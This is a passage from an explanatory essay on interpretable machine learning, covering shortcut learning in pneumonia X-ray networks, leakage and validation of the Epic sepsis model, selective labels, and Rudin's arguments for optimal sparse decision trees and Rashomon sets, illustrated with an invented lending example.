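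A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It also did worse when tested on each training hospital separately, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's, so recognising the hospital was a good way to guess the diagnosis.

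The researchers calculated that a model which ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by hospital would have an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. A rough calculation shows why. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. In a random pair with one X-ray of each kind, ranking by hospital is correct when the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, which happens 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital and guessing gets half of them right, which brings the total to about 86%.

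To check whether the networks really exploited this difference, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but the researchers varied how the cases were split between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC on X-rays from Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
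| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Of the five networks, the one that scored lowest on the familiar hospitals scored highest in Indiana. Someone who chose the network with the highest internal test score would have picked the one that did worst elsewhere.

The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. The original network's score of 0.815 has a 95% interval from 0.745 to 0.885. Hospitals also labelled X-rays differently, which might explain some of the differences between their results. Scores were lower at the new hospitals in all five original comparisons, but the drop was statistically significant in only three. Still, the experiment with the five sets is good evidence that networks take this shortcut when they can, because the researchers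 changed only where the pneumonia cases came from.

A small decision tree would make such a shortcut easy to see. Suppose the lender had combined records from two of its offices, one of which used a longer application form and lent mostly to people in financial difficulty. If the tree's first split was on whether the form had more than four pages, a loan officer would notice and question it.

Nobody can inspect an X-ray network this way, because its inputs are tens of thousands of pixels. A separate network could identify the hospital in more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify NIH. Zech and colleagues also found that a network could tell two departments of Mount Sinai apart without error. They noticed that the departments used scanners from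 different manufacturers only when they looked through the images.

### When the borrowers change

Even a tree without leaks or shortcuts can become less accurate if new cases differ from the test cases. This is called distribution shift. One form of it is a change in the mix of borrowers. The tree's accuracy is the average of the accuracy in each leaf, weighted by the share of borrowers who reach it:

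A = Σ wₖaₖ

In the invented test, 75% of borrowers had no missed payment, and the tree was right about 91% of them. Suppose that after a bad year this group shrinks to half of all borrowers, and the share in each of the other three leaves doubles. If the accuracy in each leaf stays the same, the tree's overall accuracy falls from 87% to 83%. The baseline's accuracy falls further, from 80% to 69%, because more borrowers default. The tree is now wrong more often, but its advantage over the baseline has doubled.

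A readable tree helps here because the lender can count how many new applicants reach each leaf and recalculate the accuracy before any of them has repaid or defaulted. The result is only as reliable as the accuracy estimates for the individual leaves, which are poor for the smaller ones.

Defaults can also become more common within a leaf. Suppose a large local employer closes, and the default rate among borrowers with no missed payment rises from 9% to 25%. With the original mix of borrowers, the tree's accuracy falls to about 75%. Its questions and predictions stay the same, so an officer could not detect the drop in accuracy by reading it. She might know about the closure from the news and suspect that the tree was out of date, but she could suspect the same of a black box.

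The mix of patients in hospitals changed suddenly in 2020 with the arrival of Covid-19. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan switched off alerts from a sepsis prediction model within a month of admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses had complained of too many alerts. The paper suggests that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate. It also points out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff, so the extra alerts do not prove that the model had become less accurate.

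### The Epic sepsis model

That model, the Epic Sepsis Model, was already in use at hundreds of American hospitals. It predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage the organs and kill. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software used by many hospitals, built the first version from the records of three healthcare organisations. It is a logistic regression that updates each patient's risk score several times an hour.

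*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan, which had not supplied any of the data used to develop the model. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

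Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic identified and dated sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated onset to when a doctor intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it measured how well the model predicted the sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan researchers used a different definition of a correct prediction, so the lower score does not show only the effect of moving the model to a new hospital.

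Epic disputed the findings in a statement reported by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, saying that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had not tuned the model as a hospital would. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases. It could not have changed the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Epic also said that the model would probably have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. To find them, staff would have had to respond to alerts in 6,971 stays, or about 38 stays for each patient found.

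*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) later found a more serious problem in the scores that the model had produced during 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUC was 0.87 using every score up to discharge, but 0.62 using only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the study also excluded scores from after doctors had begun ordering tests or treatment for sepsis.

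One of the model's inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics. Doctors order these when they suspect an infection, so the model could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already noticed the problem. This is leakage, since the model is supposed to warn doctors before they notice. Leakage may not explain the whole drop. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no information about doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, presumably because less information is available early in a stay.

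Anyone who read the list of inputs and asked when each one became available could have suspected this leak. The Michigan researchers had complained that the model was opaque, but Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into it. If Epic was right, hundreds of hospitals could have seen that the model used antibiotics, and many adopted it anyway. But finding out that the AUC would fall to 0.47 required the dates of doctors' orders and a new analysis, not just the list of inputs.

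Epic began work on a second version of its sepsis model in February 2021, a few months before the critical study appeared, and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. The new model combines far too many decision trees for a person to follow, and each hospital system can train it on its own patients.

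Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 visits at four health systems that had started using the second version. For each system they found the alert threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUC | Threshold (out of 100) | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
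| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version beat the first at every site. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. A hospital also can't simply copy another's threshold settings. The model did worst at the two health systems that were single large academic centres, where patients had more complicated illnesses.

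In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The same scores for the same patients had an AUC of 0.89 with the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, 0.94 with a definition used for judging hospital quality and 0.85 with one designed for public health surveillance.

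The 0.89 also covers a very mixed group. The emergency department sent the patient home in 68% of visits, and among patients it admitted to hospital, the AUC was 0.75. As with the combined X-rays, the overall AUC is probably high in large part because the model can tell two very different groups apart. When Dutta and colleagues excluded scores produced after the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUC was again 0.75. Excluding scores produced after the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures made no difference with this definition. These results suggest that Epic had removed much, but perhaps not all, of the leakage.

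The more accurate version is the one that people cannot read. Epic changed the definition of sepsis and introduced local training at the same time, so giving up readability may not be what improved it. The first version does show that a readable kind of model can perform badly for years in hundreds of hospitals. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using that version in August 2025.

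### Applicants whose outcomes nobody knows

The lender learns whether an applicant will repay only if it grants the loan. All 200 test loans went to applicants its officers had approved, so they provide little evidence about the people it turned away. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains that courts have it too. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may want to know if he will return to court, but the records show this only for released defendants.

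*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states the problem in symbols. Let Y* be 1 if an applicant would repay a loan and 0 if he would not, and let Z be 1 if the lender grants it and 0 if it refuses. The records contain only

Y = ZY*

For a refused applicant Y is always 0, whatever he would have done. If q is the share of applicants who receive loans, the tree's accuracy over all applicants is

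A = qA₁ + (1 − q)A₀

where A₁ is its accuracy on those who received loans and A₀ its accuracy on those who did not. The test estimates A₁, but the lender has no data on A₀.

Suppose the lender refused one applicant for every two it accepted. Then q is two-thirds, and 87% accuracy on the accepted applicants contributes 58 percentage points to A. The tree's overall accuracy would be 58% if it were wrong about every refused applicant and 91% if it were right about all of them. Neither extreme is likely, but the test results cannot narrow the range, however many loans they cover, because all of those loans went to accepted applicants.

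The tree may be less accurate on refused applicants than on accepted ones, because officers meet applicants and can learn things that are not in the records. Suppose that 60 people with a missed payment, low debt and an older job applied in the same period as the test borrowers. The officers approved the 20 who had a good explanation for the missed payment, such as a stay in hospital, and refused the other 40. Four of the 20 defaulted, so the tree's prediction of repayment looks right. If 30 of the other 40 would also have defaulted, the default rate on this path would be 34 out of 60, or 57%, and the tree should predict default. A lender that replaced its officers with the tree would lend to all 60.

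Statisticians can correct for the missing outcomes if two assumptions hold. One is that accepted and refused applicants with the same recorded facts would have repaid equally often, which is false in this example. The other is that every kind of applicant had some chance of being accepted. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this second assumption as rarely reasonable, because experts find some cases so clear that they always decide them the same way. If the lender's officers always refused people with debts above 90% of income, statisticians cannot work out from the records how often such people would have repaid.

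The sepsis studies have a related problem with cases that doctors missed. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If doctors missed a case and never treated it, the patient was counted as not having sepsis. A low score for that patient would have counted as a correct prediction, and a score high enough to trigger an alert would have counted as a false alarm.

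Reading the lender's tree would not reveal any of this. Selection occasionally produces a strange rule, as intensive care did for the pneumonia patients with asthma, but here the rule is ordinary and agrees with the test results. An officer would recognise the problem only if she knew how her colleagues had chosen borrowers. How much the problem matters depends on how the lender uses the tree. If officers continue to screen applicants as before and use the tree only to check the ones they would approve, the 87% was estimated on the same kind of applicants.

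### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even when the data are sound, they may not determine which model to use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, mostly from Google, argue that the same training method can often produce many models that score equally well on test data but behave differently in use. They call this underspecification. Researchers use stress tests to find these differences by checking how models respond to particular changes in the data.

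Suppose the analysts grow one tree that begins with missed payments and another that begins with the invented overdrafts, which predicted default almost as well, and both trees classify 87% of the test loans correctly. Then the local banks start raising overdraft limits automatically, so that nobody exceeds one. This doesn't affect the first tree, but if the second predicts repayment for everyone who stays within the limit, it now predicts repayment for every applicant and is no better than the baseline.

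The analysts could have discovered this in advance by changing every overdraft answer in the test data to "no" and running both trees again. An officer could also have discovered it by reading the trees. She would see that one depends entirely on overdrafts, and she might know that banks can change their overdraft limits at any time. The two trees are equally accurate on an ordinary test, so reading them would give her a reason to choose between them that the accuracy figures don't.

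The analysts can also read a small tree to see which changes are worth testing, because a change in a fact that the tree never uses cannot alter its predictions, though it might still alter how many borrowers default. This advantage shrinks as the tree grows and uses more facts.

### Tests on new cases

A reader who knows what each input means and when it was recorded can find faults that show up in the model's rules, such as a question about reminder letters or the length of an application form. A closed factory or a refused applicant changes how often the rules are right without changing the rules themselves, so the lender also needs evidence from outside its original data.

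Researchers can externally validate a finished model by testing it on data from somewhere that played no part in building it. Zech and colleagues recommend using a varied collection of hospitals, because a shortcut that works at one may fail at another. But some shortcuts work everywhere. Zech and colleagues describe how X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show the drain that doctors have inserted to treat it. A network that learned to recognise drains could do well at any hospital, yet miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. An explanation showing that the network relied on drains could reveal this problem to a doctor when an external test would not.

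Analysts can also run a prospective test, which uses cases that arise after the model is finished. Dutta and colleagues ran theirs silently. The model scored patients as they came in, but doctors did not see the scores, so the scores could not influence whom they treated or diagnosed. If the lender did this with new applicants, the tree based on reminder letters would fail, because it would have to make its predictions before the lender had sent any. However, the analysts must judge each prediction as it stood at the time of the decision. Epic's first model also produced its scores live, and its results still looked good when researchers included scores from after treatment had begun.

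A silent test would take as long as the loans take to repay, and it still would not show whether the applicants whom officers refused would have repaid. To find out, the lender would have to approve some of them at random and accept the losses. Courts and hospitals can rarely run such experiments because their mistakes harm other people.

Even a model that predicts well on new cases may not improve decisions. Wong and colleagues did not examine whether the second Epic model saved lives. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, contrasts Epic's first model with TREWS, a sepsis system that developers at Johns Hopkins University designed with nurses and intensive care doctors. A prospective study at several hospitals linked TREWS to fewer deaths and earlier antibiotics. The commentary credits much of this to staff involvement, but acknowledges that the two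 systems also differed in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support hospitals gave them.

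## Whether a readable model has to be less accurate

Epic's second sepsis model predicted better than its first, but it is too complex for anyone to read. Leo Breiman, a statistician who helped invent CART, thought this kind of trade-off was normal. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, his later method, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

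A random forest consists of perhaps 50 or 100 trees, each of which picks its splits from a random selection of the inputs. To classify a case, all the trees vote and the most popular answer wins. Breiman compared forests with single CART trees on ten datasets. These are the shares of test cases that each method got wrong:

| Dataset | Single tree | Forest | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
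| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% | 10.9 |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% | 9.0 |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% | 8.4 |
| Satellite | 14.8% | 8.6% | 6.2 |
| Ionosphere | 11.2% | 5.5% | 5.7 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% | 3.0 |
| Soybean | 8.6% | 5.7% | 2.9 |
| DNA | 6.2% | 3.9% | 2.3 |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% | 1.1 |
| Shuttle | 0.062% | 0.007% | 0.055 |

Breiman concluded that accuracy and simplicity are in conflict, and called this the Occam dilemma. He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

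His A+ for interpretability seems fair for the lender's tree, which has four leaves. But a tree that recognises letters needs at least 26 leaves, one for each letter, and probably far more to be accurate. Some of the single trees in the table may therefore have been hard to read too, and if so, their users gave up accuracy for little readability.

In a 2025 reply to Breiman, Rudin argues that he judged all decision trees by CART, which picks the best split at each step but never searches for the best tree as a whole. CART may therefore miss a small tree that predicts much better. She does not blame him for this, because the computers of 1984 could not have run a full search.

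She also thinks his other example of a simple model, linear regression, was too simple. In a linear model, a person's predicted risk of committing another crime has to rise or fall at a constant rate with age. The actual risk falls and then levels off, which a GAM can represent with a curve that people can still read.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), raised a similar objection at the time in a comment on Breiman's paper. He wrote that all of his models with between 27 and 36 inputs had performed equally well on test data. One of them, which he called the Fat Scorecard, slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that Hoadley's case was an exception, but Rudin believes it is the norm.

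### Searching for the best small tree

Rudin's objection depends on whether a better search finds better trees. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, presented a search program called GOSDT. It scores each tree T with the formula that CART uses for pruning, the training error plus a penalty λ for each of the L leaves:

S(T) = R(T) + λL

CART applies this formula only to cut-down versions of the one tree it grows, whereas GOSDT looks for the lowest score among all possible trees. The penalty counts leaves because people find trees with fewer leaves easier to understand, according to research cited in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025).

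A greedy program can miss an accurate tree that a full search would find. Suppose that half of the lender's borrowers get their wages on the 1st of the month and half on the 15th. In each group, half have repayments due on the 1st and half on the 15th, and borrowers default whenever the two dates differ, and only then. Splitting on payday gives two groups in which half the borrowers default, so the split appears useless, and so does splitting on the due date. A greedy program would split on something else or stop, although using both dates gives a tree with four leaves that classifies every borrower correctly.

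A full search cannot score every tree, because even a tree with three questions has millions of versions. GOSDT saves time by ruling out whole families of trees at once, a method known as branch and bound. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best tree so far has four leaves and a training error of 12%, for a score of 0.16. The program is working on an unfinished tree whose two completed leaves already misclassify 14% of all the training loans. Every tree that could grow from it will have at least three leaves and a score of at least 0.17, so the program can discard them all.

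GOSDT also reuses its work. Asking about missed payments and then debt leads to the same group of borrowers as asking about debt and then missed payments, so the program only has to find the best way of dividing that group once. When GOSDT finishes its search, it has proved that no tree has a lower score on the training data. If the analysts stop it early, it reports how far its current tree's score could be from the best one.

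A program that evaluates whole trees, such as GOSDT, can also optimise the lender's real goal directly. It can minimise errors, or count a missed default as several times worse than a wrong refusal. Greedy programs need a substitute such as Gini impurity, because accuracy is a poor guide to a single split. In the lender's training data, for example, splitting on the job question separates riskier borrowers from safer ones, but most people in both groups repaid, so the predictions and the accuracy stay the same.

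*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of the two approaches, using 109 public datasets with between 250 and 100,000 cases each. When both kinds of tree were limited to the same depth, the optimal trees were more accurate on new cases by an average of 1.3 percentage points at a depth of three, 1.6 at four and 1.7 at five. Babbar and colleagues cite earlier research that found larger gaps on some datasets, of up to ten points.

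When van der Linden and colleagues removed CART's depth limit, its average accuracy rose very slightly above that of optimal trees with a depth of five, but its trees were five times larger. On an electricity dataset, with 10,000 training cases, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with more than 100. For a standard test problem called Monk 2, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows a CART tree with 16 leaves beside a GOSDT tree with nine. The main benefit of the better search is therefore a readable tree that is as accurate as a much larger CART tree.

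The more trees a program considers, the more likely it is to find one that fits the training data by luck, and critics have warned since the 1990s that optimal trees would overfit. Van der Linden and colleagues found that this did happen on small datasets when nobody tuned the size of the trees. When they chose the size by cross-validation, the optimal trees did better than CART trees of the same depth, even on artificial data to which they had added errors.

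The other obstacle used to be the time it took to search for the best tree. Babbar and colleagues noticed that greedy choices reduce accuracy most near the top of a tree and very little near the leaves. Their program searches the upper levels thoroughly and fills in the lower ones greedily at first, which makes it over 100 times faster than the best optimal methods with almost no loss of accuracy. The lender has 1,000 loans and a few dozen questions, so it could run any of these programs.

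### Small trees against black boxes

All of these results compare one tree with another. Breiman gave trees a B for predictive accuracy based on a comparison with forests, and an optimal tree that matches a large CART tree could still be less accurate than a forest by the margins in his table.

*Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (McTavish, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) compared small trees with a black box, a boosted ensemble of 100 trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Of the seven datasets, three were about criminals reoffending, two were about whether people would use coupons, one was about credit risk and one was an artificial spiral of points.

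They also used boosted ensembles to speed up the search for a small tree. A numerical input such as income can have thousands of possible thresholds, so they kept only those that mattered to the ensemble. They had the program stop improving any part of the tree that already matched the ensemble's accuracy on the same cases. The resulting trees were competitive with the black box and sometimes beat it on test data.

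The paper shows two of these trees for the COMPAS data, which cover 6,907 people. One has seven leaves, took half a second to find and classified 68.9% of test cases correctly. The other has nine leaves, took 35 seconds and classified 69.6% correctly. Both accuracies come from one fold of a five-fold cross-validation, or about 1,380 people, so each has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. The difference between the trees therefore means little, and a gap of a point or two between either tree and the black box would also be hard to detect on a single fold.

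McTavish and colleagues also prove a guarantee about the training data:

tree's error − ensemble's error ≤ λ(H′ − H)

Here H is the number of leaves in the tree the search finds, and H′ is the number a single tree would need to copy the ensemble's predictions after the ensemble's thresholds have been thinned out. If H′ is close to H, the small tree must be nearly as accurate as the black box. But if copying the ensemble takes 100 leaves and the search returns a tree with ten, the tree could be nine percentage points less accurate and still satisfy the guarantee, given the penalty of 0.001 used for COMPAS. The case for small trees on these datasets therefore rests more on their measured accuracy than on the theorem.

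Results elsewhere are mixed. On the pneumonia data, Caruana's GAM ranked patients slightly better than a random forest or a boosted ensemble. On Bastani and colleagues' diabetes data, a random forest had an AUC of 0.84 and an ordinary tree only 0.70. The tree was built greedily, so a better search might have narrowed the gap, but the usual gains from better search seem small compared with that gap. A GAM might have done better than a tree built either way, so a lender that wants a readable model should try more than one kind.

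Very large datasets can also favour complex models. Van der Linden and colleagues trained trees on three such datasets, the largest with 940,160 cases. CART's accuracy kept improving as they added data, while its trees grew to as many as tens of thousands of nodes. Optimal trees with a depth of three eventually fell behind in accuracy. They have at most eight leaves, too few to represent the fine distinctions that can be learned from so much data.

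Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* that people still often have to choose between interpretable models with limited performance and black boxes. They give this as the reason for their project to build better interpretable models, not as a result they measured. Still, it shows that not all researchers who favour readable models share Rudin's view that the conflict has mostly gone away.

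### The Rashomon set

Rudin's theory of why simple models so often do well starts from another of Breiman's observations, that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same events.

Breiman gave the example of a statistician choosing the best five of a dataset's 30 variables for a linear equation. There are about 140,000 possible choices. Breiman wrote out three equations that might have errors within 1% of one another. Only one variable appears in more than one of them.

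The Rashomon set is the collection of all models whose score is close to the best. Babbar and colleagues define it for trees as

{T : S(T) ≤ S* + ε and depth(T) ≤ d}

where S* is the lowest score of any tree with a depth of at most d, and ε is the margin that the analysts are willing to accept. Suppose the lender allows only one question. A tree that predicts default for everyone who missed a payment is wrong about 152 of the 800 training loans, or 19%. One that predicts default for everyone who exceeded an overdraft limit is wrong about 154, or 19.25%. If no other question does better, and ε is half a percentage point, both trees are in the set.

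Breiman used the Rashomon effect to argue against statisticians who believed that their simple equations described reality, since another equation might have fitted the data just as well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, used it to argue for simple models. They reasoned that if a great many models are nearly as good as the best, some of them are probably simple.

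Their argument depends on there being many good models, which Rudin attributes to noise. Outcomes are noisy if people with identical records can end up differently. For example, two borrowers may have the same job, debts and payment history, but one falls ill and defaults. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complex models that fitted the training data well do worse on new cases. Analysts see this in validation and restrict themselves to simpler models. The share of models that are about as good as the best one, called the Rashomon ratio, is larger in this smaller collection.

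Noise also shrinks the differences between models directly, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose that a model would be wrong about a share e of cases if there were no noise, and that chance then reverses each outcome with probability q. The model is now wrong if it was right before and the outcome was reversed, or if it was wrong before and the outcome was not. Its error becomes

(1 − e)q + e(1 − q) = q + (1 − 2q)e

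Suppose a complex model has an error of 2% and a simple one has an error of 10%. If chance reverses a quarter of the outcomes, their errors rise to 26% and 30%, and the gap falls from eight points to four. If it reverses 40% of them, the gap is only 1.6 points. The complex model still captures more of the underlying pattern, but no model could avoid most of the remaining errors.

The other half of the argument shows that a large enough Rashomon set contains a simple model. It assumes that every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ of it, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. If the Rashomon set contains some complex model together with everything within δ of it, then it also contains a simple model, whose score is by definition within ε of the best. If the set contains several such regions that don't overlap, it contains at least one simple model for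 each.

The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that the data are noisy enough to produce a large set of models and that simple models can come close to complex ones. Either assumption may fail. If simple models can't represent the pattern in the data, the set could contain millions of models and no simple ones. Rudin also counts GAMs and optimised trees as simple, so her conclusion doesn't extend to every linear equation or every tree that CART grows.

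### Problems with little noise

Rudin accepts that extremely complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language, which she regards as problems with little noise. For example, whether a photograph contains a chair is not a matter of chance. On noisy problems, she says, such networks have had little success.

Breiman's results fit this pattern fairly well. His single trees trailed forests by the most on handwritten digits and letters, which people can usually identify with certainty. On the diabetes data, where even the forest misclassified about 24% of cases, the gap was only about one percentage point. The glass data fit less well, because the forest misclassified about 22% of cases and still beat the tree by more than eight points. That dataset has only 214 samples of six types of glass, so many of the errors may come from too little data rather than from noise.

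A high error rate therefore doesn't show that a simple model is good enough. The lender's tree is wrong about 13% of loans. Some of those borrowers may have defaulted because of accidents that no record could predict, while others may fit a pattern that the tree is too small to capture. The lender can find out only by training some good black boxes and checking whether they are more accurate. Rudin's claim about neural networks also describes the methods that existed when she made it, so the lender should try current ones.

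Even this check is difficult with a small test set, because the lender would need about 1,600 test loans to have a good chance of detecting a true lead of two points. That lead is larger than the average gain from optimal search in the study of 109 datasets, so a lender of this size may never learn from its own data whether such a gap exists.

### Patterns that a small tree cannot represent

For some patterns, no small tree is accurate, however well a program searches for one. Suppose that each case has ten yes-or-no inputs, all combinations are equally common, and the outcome depends on whether the number of yeses is odd or even. A leaf reached after only nine questions is right half the time, because the tenth answer determines whether the number is odd or even. A perfect tree therefore has to ask all ten questions on every path, which requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves.

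A GAM does no better here, because it adds up a separate effect for each input and no input has any effect on its own. A person can state the rule in one short sentence, but it is very hard to write as a tree. If the analysts thought to add an input recording whether the number of yeses is odd or even, a tree with one question would be enough.

A more realistic difficulty arises when the outcome depends on comparing two quantities. Suppose that borrowers default whenever their monthly repayments exceed their spare income, and that both amounts are spread evenly and independently between zero and $1,000. On a graph with one amount on each axis, a diagonal line separates those who default from those who repay. The lender's tree compares one amount at a time with a fixed threshold, so its dividing lines are all horizontal or vertical and can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

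If the staircase has L equal steps, one for each leaf, each step leaves a triangle of misclassified borrowers between itself and the diagonal. With the square scaled to have sides of length 1, each triangle has an area of (1/L)²/2, and together the L triangles cover

L × (1/L)²/2 = 1/(2L)

A tree with ten leaves has an error of 5%, and reducing the error to 1% takes 50 leaves. The tree loses much less accuracy here than it does on odd and even numbers, and ten leaves would be good enough for many purposes. But a reader who looked at the staircase would see a list of unrelated thresholds, and might never realise that the rule was to compare repayments with spare income.

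Van der Linden and colleagues saw this effect in artificial data that they had divided with a straight line through several inputs. Without a depth limit, CART was more accurate than the depth-limited optimal trees. As they supplied more data, CART's trees grew much larger but only slightly more accurate. Some programs avoid the problem by testing a weighted sum of several inputs in each question, though such questions are harder to read. Analysts who understand lending could instead add the difference between spare income and repayments to the records.

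McTavish and colleagues calculated a depth that is always enough for a single tree to match the flexibility of an ensemble. It is 11 for an ensemble of ten trees with a depth of three, and 15 for 100 such trees. A tree with a depth of 11 can have up to 2,048 leaves, and one with a depth of 15 can have up to 32,768. They describe these depths as conservative, and the trees in their experiments usually needed far fewer leaves. But those small trees succeeded because the patterns in the datasets were fairly simple, and the lender's borrowers may not be as easy to describe.

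### Choosing among equally good trees

Analysts no longer have to accept whichever good tree their program finds. In 2022 Xin and colleagues, including Rudin, published TreeFARMS, a program that lists every small tree in the Rashomon set for a given dataset. It works much like GOSDT, except that it has to keep any tree whose score could still fall within ε of the best. Rudin notes that this would have been practically impossible on a computer from 1984.

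The lender could use such a list to choose a tree for reasons other than accuracy. If its officers suspect that clerks update employment records after a default, they could look for an equally good tree that does not ask about jobs. Jin (2025), in *VAR*, describes a tool for comparing the models in a Rashomon set to find ones that still work when some facts are missing. An example plots 152 models. A lender that cannot get overdraft records for some applicants needs a tree that does not ask about overdrafts. As long as the analysts choose the tree before they look at the 200 test loans, the test still gives a fair estimate of the tree's accuracy.

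The same list should make the officers less confident about what they can learn from any one tree. Breiman found that removing a random 2% or 3% of the training data could produce quite a different tree with almost the same test error. The lender's two one-question trees have nearly equal errors, but an officer might conclude from one that missed payments matter most and from the other that overdrafts do. An officer who reads only the first can see exactly how it makes its predictions, but she can't tell from it whether missed payments matter more than overdrafts, because the data hardly distinguish between the two.

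Breiman's favourite example of a readable tree came from his study in the late 1970s of why criminal cases took so long to reach sentencing. He showed a large tree to an audience of judges in Colorado. One of its splits separated out a district with longer delays, which he called District N. As he left, he heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people there were dragging their feet. The judge took the tree as confirmation, but it showed only that cases in District N took longer, not whether the judges there were slow, had harder cases or had too few colleagues. A slightly different sample might also have produced a tree without that split.

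Models with similar accuracy can also treat individuals differently. In the lender's training data, 20 borrowers had missed a payment without exceeding an overdraft limit, and another 20 had done the reverse. The two trees make opposite predictions for all 40, or 5% of borrowers, although their error rates differ by only 0.25 percentage points. A refused applicant in this group could fairly complain that a tree about as accurate would have approved him. Semenova and colleagues measure this disagreement across the whole Rashomon set, call it pattern diversity, and explain why it tends to increase with noise. So the noise that makes a simple tree good enough also tends to increase disagreement among the trees the lender could have chosen.

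Analysts who want to know which variables matter can examine the whole set of good models. The Rashomon Importance Distribution, a method from Rudin's group, draws many random samples from the original records, finds the good models for each sample and calculates how important each variable is across all of them. If missed payments mattered in almost every good model of every sample, the officers would have much better evidence of their importance than a single tree can give. If their importance varied widely, the officers would know that they could not tell from the data how much missed payments matter.

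Even a variable that is important in every good model may be only a proxy for a cause. Rudin thinks people should investigate causes separately from building a predictive model. To find out whether a new job makes default more likely, she would match each borrower in a new job with borrowers who have been in their jobs longer but are otherwise almost identical in the records, then compare the two groups' default rates. This is a more direct test than reading a tree, and anyone can inspect the matched borrowers. But it can match people only on recorded facts. If people who change jobs often are also more likely to have some trouble that the lender never recorded, the effect of that trouble will look like an effect of the new job.

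## What experiments show about users' trust in readable models and in accuracy figures

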